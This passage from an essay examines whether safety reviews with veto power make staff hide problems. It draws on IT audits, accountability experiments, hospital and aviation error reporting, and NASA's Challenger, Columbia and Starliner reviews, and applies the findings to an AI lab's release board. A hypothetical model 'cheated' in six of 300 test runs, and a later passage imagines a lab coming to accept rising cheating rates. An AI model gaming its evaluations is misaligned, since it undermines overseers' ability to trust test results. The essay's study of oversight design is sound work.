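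*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) examines the setting most like a safety review with a veto. An oversight board in a US state could withdraw its certification from any major IT project, which cut off funding for the larger ones. The researchers interviewed 95 people, most of them connected with nine such projects. On some projects, the team thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, so it began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the team even more defensive.

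This supports the hypothesis that a veto discourages disclosure, but the veto can't be the whole explanation, because the board oversaw all nine projects and the cycle developed on only some of them. The teams complained about unfair and unhelpful scrutiny, so auditors with the same power might have learned more if they had been more helpful. The study also didn't compare these projects with similar ones that no board could stop.

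Reviewers can also keep quiet about problems. *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) drew on interviews with 42 information systems auditors. One said that telling an executive to cancel a project he had championed for years would be "career suicide". Another said that internal auditors could never be independent, because they belonged to the same organisation. In several cases, an external auditor or consultant raised the alarm. An embedded reviewer employed by the lab could face the same pressure as these internal auditors, and one from outside the lab might face less.

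Senior managers often ignored auditors who did speak up, which Keil called the "deaf effect". The US government's health insurance website, which failed at its launch in October 2013, may be an example. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* reports that outside consultants gave a clear warning in March and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Yet some lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track.

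Keil's interviews also suggest how a strict reviewer could make staff more candid. One audit team befriended a project manager whose boss had set an unrealistic deadline, and offered to be "the ugly people" who objected to it. The manager could then admit that the project was in trouble without taking all the blame for a delay. A board with a veto could do the same for an engineer, as long as it didn't reveal who had reported the problem.

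### Answering for a view before and after taking it

Reviews can also affect how carefully people examine their own work. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when expecting to justify one's views or decisions to someone else reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. People think more self-critically if they know, before they form a view, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

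Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to have to justify their answers to another participant, whom the researchers either described as liberal or conservative or did not describe. Half wrote down their thoughts before recording a position, and half afterwards.

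Coders then scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue got a 1, while someone who saw two competing considerations but didn't connect them got a 3. The average scores were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
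| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants' thinking was most complex when they didn't know the audience's views and hadn't yet taken a position. Once they had taken one, expecting an audience made their thinking simpler. Taking a position had no such effect on people who answered anonymously, so it doesn't explain the change by itself.

Everyone who expected an audience knew about it before taking a position. The engineer has likewise known for months that the board will meet, so telling staff early about a review may not be enough. Three weeks before release, she has probably told several people that the release is on track, and she may now honestly believe that six bad runs in 300 are noise. The board would need to ask staff for their doubts in writing before the team declares the model ready.

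A reviewer whose views are obvious creates another difficulty. Participants who wrote down their thoughts before giving their positions shifted towards the audience's politics when they knew them. On a 7-point scale from conservative to liberal, their average position was 5.49 for a liberal audience, 4.37 for a conservative one and 4.80 for no audience. Staff who haven't made up their minds might likewise tell an adversarial reviewer what she seems to want to hear, which could produce more reports of problems but not necessarily better ones. Those with settled views may instead defend them more firmly. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

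The differences in complexity were small, however, and every average was well below 3. The participants were also discussing opinions and had no private facts to hide. The experiment gives a reason to think that late review makes people worse at seeing problems in their own work, but it doesn't show that they would hide the problems they do see.

### Judging the process or the outcome

The effect of accountability also depends on what the audience judges. Under outcome accountability, a lab would judge the engineer by results, such as whether her model passes its review or later causes an incident. Under process accountability, it would judge how she worked, including whether she ran the agreed tests and kept the failures in the log. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of judging people on process, and points out blind spots in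 it.

Process accountability is attractive in a late review because the engineer can't undo the six runs in which her model cheated, but she can still decide whether to report them. If the lab judges her by how thoroughly she looked, finding a seventh run is evidence that she did her job, whereas it would count against her if the lab judged her by the model's score.

The risk is that staff will do only what the checklist requires. An engineer who has run every test on the list may feel no need to mention something odd that she noticed outside those tests. A board must also consider outcomes when it decides on the release, since a model can be unsafe even if careful people tested it. It could judge the staff by their process and the model by its behaviour, but only if staff believe that a bad result for the model won't count against them.

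### From students to engineers with shares

People do hesitate to give bad news at work. Dibble's 2008 review describes staff at an agency for disabled people who took longer to tell applicants that they had been refused aid than that they had been granted it. Laboratory findings on accountability may carry over less well to the workplace. In *Do the Right Thing*, researchers simulated a meeting about advertising copy with real agency staff, and accountability had considerably different effects from those found in the laboratory. It sometimes led staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it wasn't the most accurate. Besides the board, an engineer answers to her manager and teammates, and she may care more about their opinion because she has to keep working with them.

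Ambition can also make reporting less honest. Keil, Smith and colleagues describe earlier research in which people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport a project's status. In another survey, people who thought their organisation followed its rules strictly tended to misreport less than those who thought self-interest dominated. An ambitious engineer who reports bad news may be risking a promotion, which is a higher stake than the awkward moment a student risks in a laboratory experiment.

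Owning shares in the company raises an engineer's stakes further, and could make her either more or less likely to disclose a problem. In the small model, an engineer who loses 5 from a delay discloses a problem if the chance that it surfaces anyway exceeds 0.20. If owning shares raised that loss to 50, the threshold would rise to 0.36. But her shares would also lose value if the public later learned that the company had concealed the problem. If this raised her penalty for concealment from 50 to 150, the threshold would fall to 0.19. An engineer who expects to sell her shares before the problem surfaces would lose money on them from a delay but not from the scandal, so she would have more reason to keep quiet.

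## Error reporting in hospitals and aviation when blame is reduced

Nurses and air traffic controllers who admit mistakes may lose their jobs or licences, so they have stronger reasons to keep quiet than students in a laboratory. Hospitals and aviation authorities still rely on them to report errors, and some have tried to get more reports by reducing the blame that follows.

### More errors in the better-led units

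Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected hospital units with good leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. She tested this on eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals, in a 1996 paper that Psych Safety summarises in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

For six months, medical investigators working independently of Edmondson looked for drug errors in each unit. They read patients' charts and made informal visits every day, and collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient as well as errors that could have. Error rates in the units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Edmondson also sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. The survey, based on one for airline cockpit crews, asked among other things how well the nurse manager coached staff and how well people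 in the unit got on.

The units that rated themselves and their managers more highly had more errors. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings of the units matched exactly.) The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for the severity of illness, which suggests that well-led units did not have more errors just because their patients were sicker and needed more drugs.

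She concluded that the investigators probably found more errors in the better-led units because staff there were more willing to report them. If those units had really made more errors, the extra ones should also have appeared in the patients' charts. But coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, and only 0.31 with errors they also found in the charts. Harm that involved no human error, which staff had no reason to hide, had no relationship with leadership.

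A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the eight units, interviewed their staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. The manager of the unit he ranked as most open thought that staff needed a "nonpunitive environment". A nurse under the most authoritarian manager recalled feeling "on trial" after she had hurt a patient. Edmondson said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* that these differences exist at the level of small work groups, not whole organisations. Teams in the same lab could therefore differ in how candid they are with the same review board.

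With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above 0 to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The survey also measured willingness to report directly, but that measure's correlation with the error rate was only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light, so the open units may have made either fewer or more errors than the others.

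Later work on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that admitting errors or doubts will not be punished, builds on her 1996 paper, although the paper did not use the term. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a review of research on nursing teams, found that studies associated a lack of psychological safety with silence, underreporting and concealment of errors. There is much less research on whether psychological safety protects patients. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases for quantitative studies that compared psychological safety with objective safety outcomes, and only nine papers qualified.

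Such studies also have to choose their outcome carefully. Some nursing researchers treat fewer reported medication errors as a benefit, but Edmondson's results suggest that fear can also lead staff to report fewer errors. Deaths or infections would be a better outcome, as long as someone other than the staff involved counts them.

### How much of the silence is fear

Evidence collected by the inspector general of the US health department suggests that staff's fear of blame is not the main reason hospitals miss errors, despite the impression Edmondson's study might give. Reviewers had examined the hospital records of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, who left hospital in October 2008, and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their own incident reporting systems had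 captured these events, and got answers for 293.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that every hospital in the study had a reporting system, but staff had reported 40 of the 293 events that harmed patients, or about 14%. They had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which killed or permanently disabled the patient.

The inspectors also asked hospital administrators why staff hadn't reported the rest. The administrators thought staff had not seen 62% of all events as something to report. Often nobody had made a visible mistake, or the harm was a known side effect or so common that people had got used to it. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff reported every patient fall, since hospitals give falls a lot of attention, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events.

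If the administrators were right, staff knowingly left out at most about 29% of the events that went unreported (25 of every 86). Even those omissions may not have been due to fear, since the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that someone else would report the event. Relying on someone else to report is risky, because many of the employees in Milliken's interviews said that their co-workers knew about a problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

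The 29% may understate the role of fear. Administrators gave the explanations about two years after the events, and a nurse who had been afraid to report was unlikely to tell them so. Administrators and staff may also have preferred to blame a failure to report on a misunderstanding. The inspectors counted harm whether or not anyone had made an error, so staff had nothing to fear from reporting many of the events. Edmondson counted errors, which are more likely to incriminate someone.

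*The Proportion of Self-Reported Medication Administration Errors and Associated Factors* describes a survey of 259 nurses at a teaching hospital in Saudi Arabia. Of these nurses, 84.1% identified a high workload as a reason for not reporting medication errors, and 42.5% identified fear of legal action.

Removing blame would help people who are afraid to report, but not people who don't think there is anything to report. An engineer who mistakes six bad runs in 300 for noise is like a nurse who mistakes an infection for a normal complication. The reporting of patient falls is encouraging because staff had learned exactly what to report and did so every time.

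The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49% of the harmful events, and that the inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%. The 49% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 86%, because it also covers ways of detecting harm other than staff reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, so staff may not have become any more willing to report.

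Staff again often failed to see the events as harm, which was the reason for 46% of the missed events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Hospitals said they should have captured only 8% of them.

Hospitals also investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events that had enough information, and made improvements after 11. Mark Graban, a writer on patient safety, argues in Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) that staff stay silent more because they have learned that reporting changes nothing than because they are afraid. If he is right, staff might report more to a reviewer with the power to act, as the hypothesis in favour of a veto predicts. But the inspectors' figures don't show that this is why staff kept quiet.

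Hospitals also underreported events to the government. Of the 94 events they had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15, but they reported 5, according to Fierce Healthcare. An outside reviewer may therefore not hear about a problem even if a lab's staff are candid with their managers.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

Pilots in the United States can report a safety problem without telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can fine them or suspend their certificates. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, traces this arrangement to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in aviation weren't sharing information.

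The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for the space agency NASA to collect the reports, because it expected to hear more if someone else kept the names. NASA has no power to punish pilots. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report of an actual or potential safety problem. An identification strip on the form carries the reporter's details.
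2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. It leaves the names in these reports.
3. With any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter for more detail. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy.
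4. NASA deletes everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report. If the problem is urgent, it promptly alerts the FAA without giving names.
5. NASA publishes regular findings from the reports, and the FAA uses them to correct hazards.

The FAA promises not to use reports made to NASA to take action against anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It also offers protection from penalties when it discovers a violation in some other way. For example, a pilot might drift from her assigned altitude without knowing whether the controller noticed. If the controller did, the FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days. She can prove that she did with the stamped strip NASA returns to her.

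The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years.

Reporting to NASA therefore has little downside for the pilot and protects her if someone else reports the same event. AOPA notes that pilots often file for this reason, so the system gets reports even from people who care only about their own record. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

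Because the reports are anonymous, the FAA can't go back to a particular crew with questions. It also can't tell from voluntary reports how common a hazard is.

NASA's role also differs from that of a safety board with a veto, because a report to NASA doesn't ground the pilot's next flight. The system removes most of the blame, and disclosure to it causes almost no delay. In the model of a late review, however, delay hurt the company more than blame did. A lab that copied NASA's role by appointing a separate person to receive reports would still face that delay.

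### Denmark changes its law

Pilots had long sent reports to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration, but they had no protection from the press or from prosecution. In 1997, freedom-of-information rules forced the administration to reveal what the reports contained. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the administration's directors (Christensen, 2007). The number rose after a new law protected the people who filed reports.

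In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were also not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. They feared sanctions, particularly if they were partly at fault, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which draws on an account by an investigator at Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on national television that year, and Parliament then unanimously changed the law.

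The law, which came into force in August 2001, requires controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports to report incidents or risk a fine. In return, anyone who reports within 72 hours gets immunity from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The authorities must keep the reports confidential, and revealing them is an offence.

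The rules also make not reporting riskier when two people see the same event. If a pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so each has a reason to file. The 72-hour limit also leaves them little time to wait and see whether the problem goes away. By contrast, an engineer with ten days before a board meeting could try to fix the problem secretly in that time.

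Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives the best-known result of the reform, an increase in reports to Naviair from 15 in the year before to 980 in the first year. This increase overstates how much more candid controllers became, because the new system also covered many kinds of events that they had not previously reported. Reports of losses of separation, which they had already been filing, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the actual number of these incidents stayed the same, controllers became about three times as likely to report them.

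Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. The administration received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. If pilots were still filing at half the 1996 rate just before the reform, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of that rate. Part of the increase may therefore have been a recovery from the 1997 decline.

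Which part of the reform worked is also unclear. Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at once. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, set up a new investigation department and told people what happened to their reports. The halving of reports after 1997 is better evidence for the effect of confidentiality, because the main change at that time was that outsiders could read the reports.

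### Whether more reports made flying safer

Christensen's presentation contains one set of figures that bears on safety itself. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Danish private aviation had this many:

| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The reports showed that the problem was mainly leisure flying at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. The administration had begun a campaign on runway incursions in autumn 2002, aimed partly at flying clubs and training schools. Reported incursions then more than doubled, perhaps because the campaign taught pilots to recognise and report them, before falling by more than 80% in three years.

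Since these figures come from reports, pilots could have stopped reporting incursions rather than stopped causing them. This seems unlikely, because reporting as a whole did not fall. The administration received an average of 3,700 reports a year up to early 2007, slightly more than in 2002. It is therefore plausible that the reports helped make that airport safer.

The evidence supports little more than that. The counts are small, and a year as bad as 2003 would probably have been followed by better ones anyway. There is no similar country without the reform to compare Denmark with, and fatal accidents are too rare in a small country to show a trend over five years.

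Reports can prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. The Danish administration did so with its runways, but American hospitals mostly did not. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that care had harmed about a quarter of Medicare patients in October 2018, compared with 27% in October 2008, although hospitals were apparently capturing a larger share of these events.

### Just culture and the line it needs

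Denmark and the FAA both exclude some behaviour from protection. The principle behind this is just culture, which means that an organisation encourages people to report safety problems but makes clear which conduct it won't accept. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's report, the psychologist James Reason contrasts just culture with the "no-blame" culture of the 1990s, which he thought was better than routine punishment but failed to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things.

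The report uses David Marx's scale of four kinds of conduct. A controller who misreads a number has made a human error. One who overlooks a risk that a reasonable controller would have noticed is negligent. One who sees the risk and takes it without good reason is reckless, and one who foresees the bad result and goes ahead anyway has committed a wilful violation. Marx's work supports disciplining people only for recklessness or worse, because punishment can't deter people from taking risks they don't know about.

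Reason proposed a substitution test for judging whether someone is to blame for an error. Investigators ask the person's peers whether someone with the same job, training and experience might have made the same error in the same situation. If so, the person is probably blameless. Reason reported that aviation organisations judged only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable, so staff could in principle report the other 90% without fear.

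Someone still has to decide which actions belong to the 10%, and a person considering a report has to guess that decision in advance. New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to set the threshold at recklessness, but the country's law also penalised carelessness. The regulator believed this made many people in aviation hesitate to report safety failures to it, and it wanted the law changed. Traficom's *Just culture*, a page from the Finnish regulator, explains that European Union rules protect people from their employers when they report aviation incidents, except, in practice, in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. A controller may find it hard to tell ordinary negligence from gross negligence, especially in their own conduct.

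The American and Danish systems also give the outcome more weight than the principle allows, because both exclude accidents. Marx criticised employers who punish people according to how much damage they caused, since nobody fully controls the consequences of a mistake. A pilot who misreads an altitude and passes close to another aircraft can get protection, but not if the same mistake causes a collision. Excluding accidents leaves staff least protected when the harm is greatest, though regulators may have no choice, because the public would hardly accept immunity after a fatal crash.

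Much depends on who decides whether an error was acceptable. At Naviair, incident investigators keep the reports in a locked compartment and may give management a reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. Most investigators must also keep working as controllers, which gives them credibility with the people whose cases they judge. A controller whose competence is in doubt may face retraining or lose the right to do the job. SKYbrary's article stresses that the purpose is never to punish, but a controller who expects to lose a position may see little difference.

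In hospitals, a court may decide whether to punish an error after the employer has already made its own decision. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a study of how nurses reacted to one such case, describes how RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, Tennessee, made a medication error that killed a patient and promptly reported it, as her hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. A promise from the hospital not to punish her would not have bound the prosecutor. Denmark's air traffic controllers are protected from prosecution for most errors because their parliament wrote that protection into law.

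## NASA's launch reviews before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

A NASA space shuttle had to pass a series of readiness reviews before it could launch, and the top officials could stop any launch. Two shuttles nevertheless broke up in flight, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts on each. Both times, engineers had been worried about the part that failed.

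### How the flight readiness review worked

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described four levels of review. At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready. Project managers at NASA's centres checked and endorsed those certificates at Level III, then passed them to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. A management team met the day before launch to deal with anything new.

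A Level III manager therefore reviewed his contractor's work and then vouched for it to superiors who could stop the launch.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. In December 1982, NASA classified the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint in July 1985 after engineers found that gas had eroded a secondary O-ring on an earlier flight. The constraint formally barred launches until the problem was addressed, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

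Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers, and no rule required Mulloy to report these to them. Projects did have to log every flight anomaly with Aldrich's office, but Mulloy's project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem.

Waivers were still common when Columbia flew. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

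### The night before Challenger's launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah thought this was too cold for the O-rings and raised their concern with Marshall by telephone that afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood them to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers were only raising questions. Reinartz told the commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

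A longer teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that cold would harden the rings and make them slower to seal. His main evidence was a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot had got past the first ring and blackened the grease along a 110-degree arc of one joint. Someone objected that soot had also got through on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that there had been much less soot on that launch, but when the others asked him to quantify the risk, he could not. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

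Mulloy disputed the reasoning. He later acknowledged he may have said that such a rule could delay the launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes.

During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they realised nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The people at Marshall had not heard the argument in Utah because Thiokol had muted its line.

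Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers' evidence could not prove this. Suppose it was consistent with anything from a 1% to a 20% chance of disaster. The launch would then go ahead if the engineers had to prove that the booster would fail, but stop if the managers had to prove that it was safe. Reviewers can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same data even when nobody hides anything.

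At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said that the launch rules covered weather in the recovery area but set no temperature limit for the joints, and that Level III had settled the O-ring question. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was sure that he would have stopped the launch if he had known, although he said so after the accident.

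Thiokol's engineers volunteered their doubts hours before launch, when delay was most expensive, which would not be expected if a veto makes people conceal problems. Because Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, Thiokol also had an effective veto, and Marshall's officials pressured the company. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

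Mulloy and Reinartz's conduct fits the concealment hypothesis better. They knew of a dispute that their superiors could have reopened, and they did not tell them about it. The commission was troubled by a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. But both men had reviewed the problem and accepted Thiokol's final answer, so they may have thought there was nothing left to report.

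### Problems recorded and accepted

The commission found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA minimised them in briefings and reports, which could suggest that managers deliberately hid a danger they recognised. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that managers had stopped seeing the problems as a danger through the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation repeatedly accepts departures from its own standards until they seem normal.

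According to Vaughan, the engineers did not expect hot gas to reach the O-rings. When it did, they investigated, found that the damaged ring had still sealed, and judged the damage an acceptable risk. When similar damage occurred again, it seemed to be within past experience. Each decision followed NASA's procedures and left a record. The engineers who later objected had taken part in some of those decisions.

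Some of the testimony supports her. Thiokol had cut large pieces out of O-rings in tests and found that they still sealed. One of the charts Boisjoly showed that night came from an earlier presentation in Washington, and he said it set out the rationale for continuing to fly. Managers who wanted to suppress the problem would probably not have presented it there. NASA headquarters and Marshall had also reviewed the joint together in the summer of 1985, although they left Aldrich out.

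Vaughan's explanation is weaker for the night before the launch, when the engineers said clearly that they had no experience launching in such cold. By then, however, Marshall could cite 24 successful flights and a documented reason for accepting the risk. The experiments on accountability suggest that people defend positions they have already committed to, and these managers had signed the readiness certificates two weeks earlier.

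An AI lab's standards could drift in the same way. If a lab releases a model that cheats in 2% of runs and nothing bad happens, its engineers may treat 2% as normal for the next model and accept 3% as close enough to that.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* identifies three attempts to have the military photograph the wing in orbit:

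1. On 17 January, the head of the group that analysed launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, who agreed to look into it.
2. On 21 January, a contractor's manager, whose staff were on the team assessing the damage, asked another shuttle manager, Lambert Austin, what it would take to get pictures. Austin telephoned the Defense Department but said he was only gathering information.
3. Later that day, the whole assessment team agreed to ask for pictures. Its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed the request to his own engineering department instead of the managers running the mission, who consequently saw it as something engineers would like, not something the flight needed.

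Hale called a defence official on the morning of 22 January to request pictures of Columbia, and the military began planning how to take them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the assessment team, which took the cancellation as a final refusal. Rocha wrote an email protesting against the decision but did not send it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, when hot gas entered the damaged wing.

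Harwood (2003), in *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, reported Ham's defence that she had never received a formal request. A member of the accident board told Aerospace America that Ham and other managers "really suppressed open communications". These accounts can both be true, because the engineers' requests did reach managers, but through channels that let Ham treat them as unofficial.

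Ham also had reasons not to want an answer. According to notes the accident board obtained, she said NASA could do nothing even if the pictures showed damage. She was due to help manage the next launch, and NASA's rules would have required a delay if foam turned out to be a serious hazard. Foam had come off the same part of the tank two flights earlier, and reviewers had cleared the following launch by calling the foam loss an accepted risk. Ham wrote in an email that the rationale for that decision "was lousy then and still is". Like Marshall's managers, she was reviewing a danger that she and her colleagues had already accepted.

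The engineers also softened their findings. A computer tool predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but they discounted the result because the tool usually exaggerated damage. Its makers had calibrated it on debris roughly 400 times smaller than the foam. The team never fully explained these uncertainties to Ham's managers. Its members did try hard to find out more, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that managers expected them to prove the wing was in danger and denied them the pictures that could have shown it.

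Columbia's case therefore looks more like a reviewer choosing not to look at a problem than like engineers hiding one. Giving Ham more power to stop things would not have helped, because she could already ask for pictures of the shuttle.

### A technical authority outside the schedule

After Challenger, NASA tried to make its safety staff more independent. It created a safety office at headquarters in 1986, but the office lacked direct authority, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. One safety manager at Johnson Space Center had to provide an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch. During Columbia's flight, NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures of the shuttle and deferred to the shuttle's managers.

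In 2002, a task force suggested that launches should require three "keys", one each for NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body. The accident board considered this proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations or intervene during a flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would grant waivers from technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and his project could not have kept O-ring erosion out of the log by calling it normal.

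NASA gave the role to its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in 2005, and he delegated it to senior specialists. The agency later divided the role into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. The people who hold these authorities report outside the programme they review and can take disagreements up to the head of the agency.

### Dissent over Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule put these authorities to a hard test in June 2024, when it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts could safely return in the capsule. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

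NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisations had worked together. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some of them felt NASA had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One compared opposing the leaders to "pushing a rock uphill". The investigators' report, quoted in Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), describes "organizational silence" among people who believed that the programme's leaders had already made up their minds. One interviewee summed up the mood as "Why bother?" These people kept quiet because they thought nothing they said would stop the flight home, not because they were afraid that the leaders would stop it.

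The technical authorities also felt that the programme's leaders undervalued or ignored them. They did not give way, but senior officials outside the programme had to step in to make sure engineers analysed more data before the final decision. This is some evidence that independent reviewers can help when a programme's own leaders stop listening. The SpaceX capsule probably helped too, because it gave the crew another way home and so made refusing much easier. A shuttle crew in orbit usually had no other way home, and some interviewees thought that leaders who had worked on the shuttle still thought as if that were the case.

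Having these authorities did not stop NASA from launching the crew. Starliner's thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving the underlying problem. The investigators attributed this partly to the programme's wish for two companies that could carry astronauts. Schedule pressure was also persistent. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so reviews often took place close to one.

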